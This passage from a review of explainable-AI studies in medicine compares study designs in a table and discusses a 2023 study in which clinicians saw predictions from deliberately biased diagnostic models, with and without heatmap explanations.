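| Study | Right and wrong advice compared | Sound and unsound explanations compared | Accuracy measured | Trust or confidence measured |
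|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisberg and colleagues | No advice | Yes | No | Satisfaction only |
| SHAP with clinical interpretation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Graded afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Yes | In a separate experiment | Yes | Yes, in language models |

None of these studies fully meets the standard, though Xu and colleagues' study comes closest among those with human participants. Spitzer and colleagues' study of radiologists also included wrong advice, but it did not vary the soundness of the explanations independently of the advice. All the advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* was correct, so that study can show that marking the relevant area helps doctors use good advice, but not whether the marks would also make them accept bad advice.

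Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested part of this design with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, and some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia because of a patient's age. Heatmaps showed that these models relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which gave clinicians a reason to reject the advice.

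The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps didn't make the wrong advice more convincing or reliably help clinicians to recognise it. The study had no unsound explanations for comparison. Researchers could add them simply by giving some clinicians a heatmap from another patient, much as Lukassen and colleagues did with their narratives.
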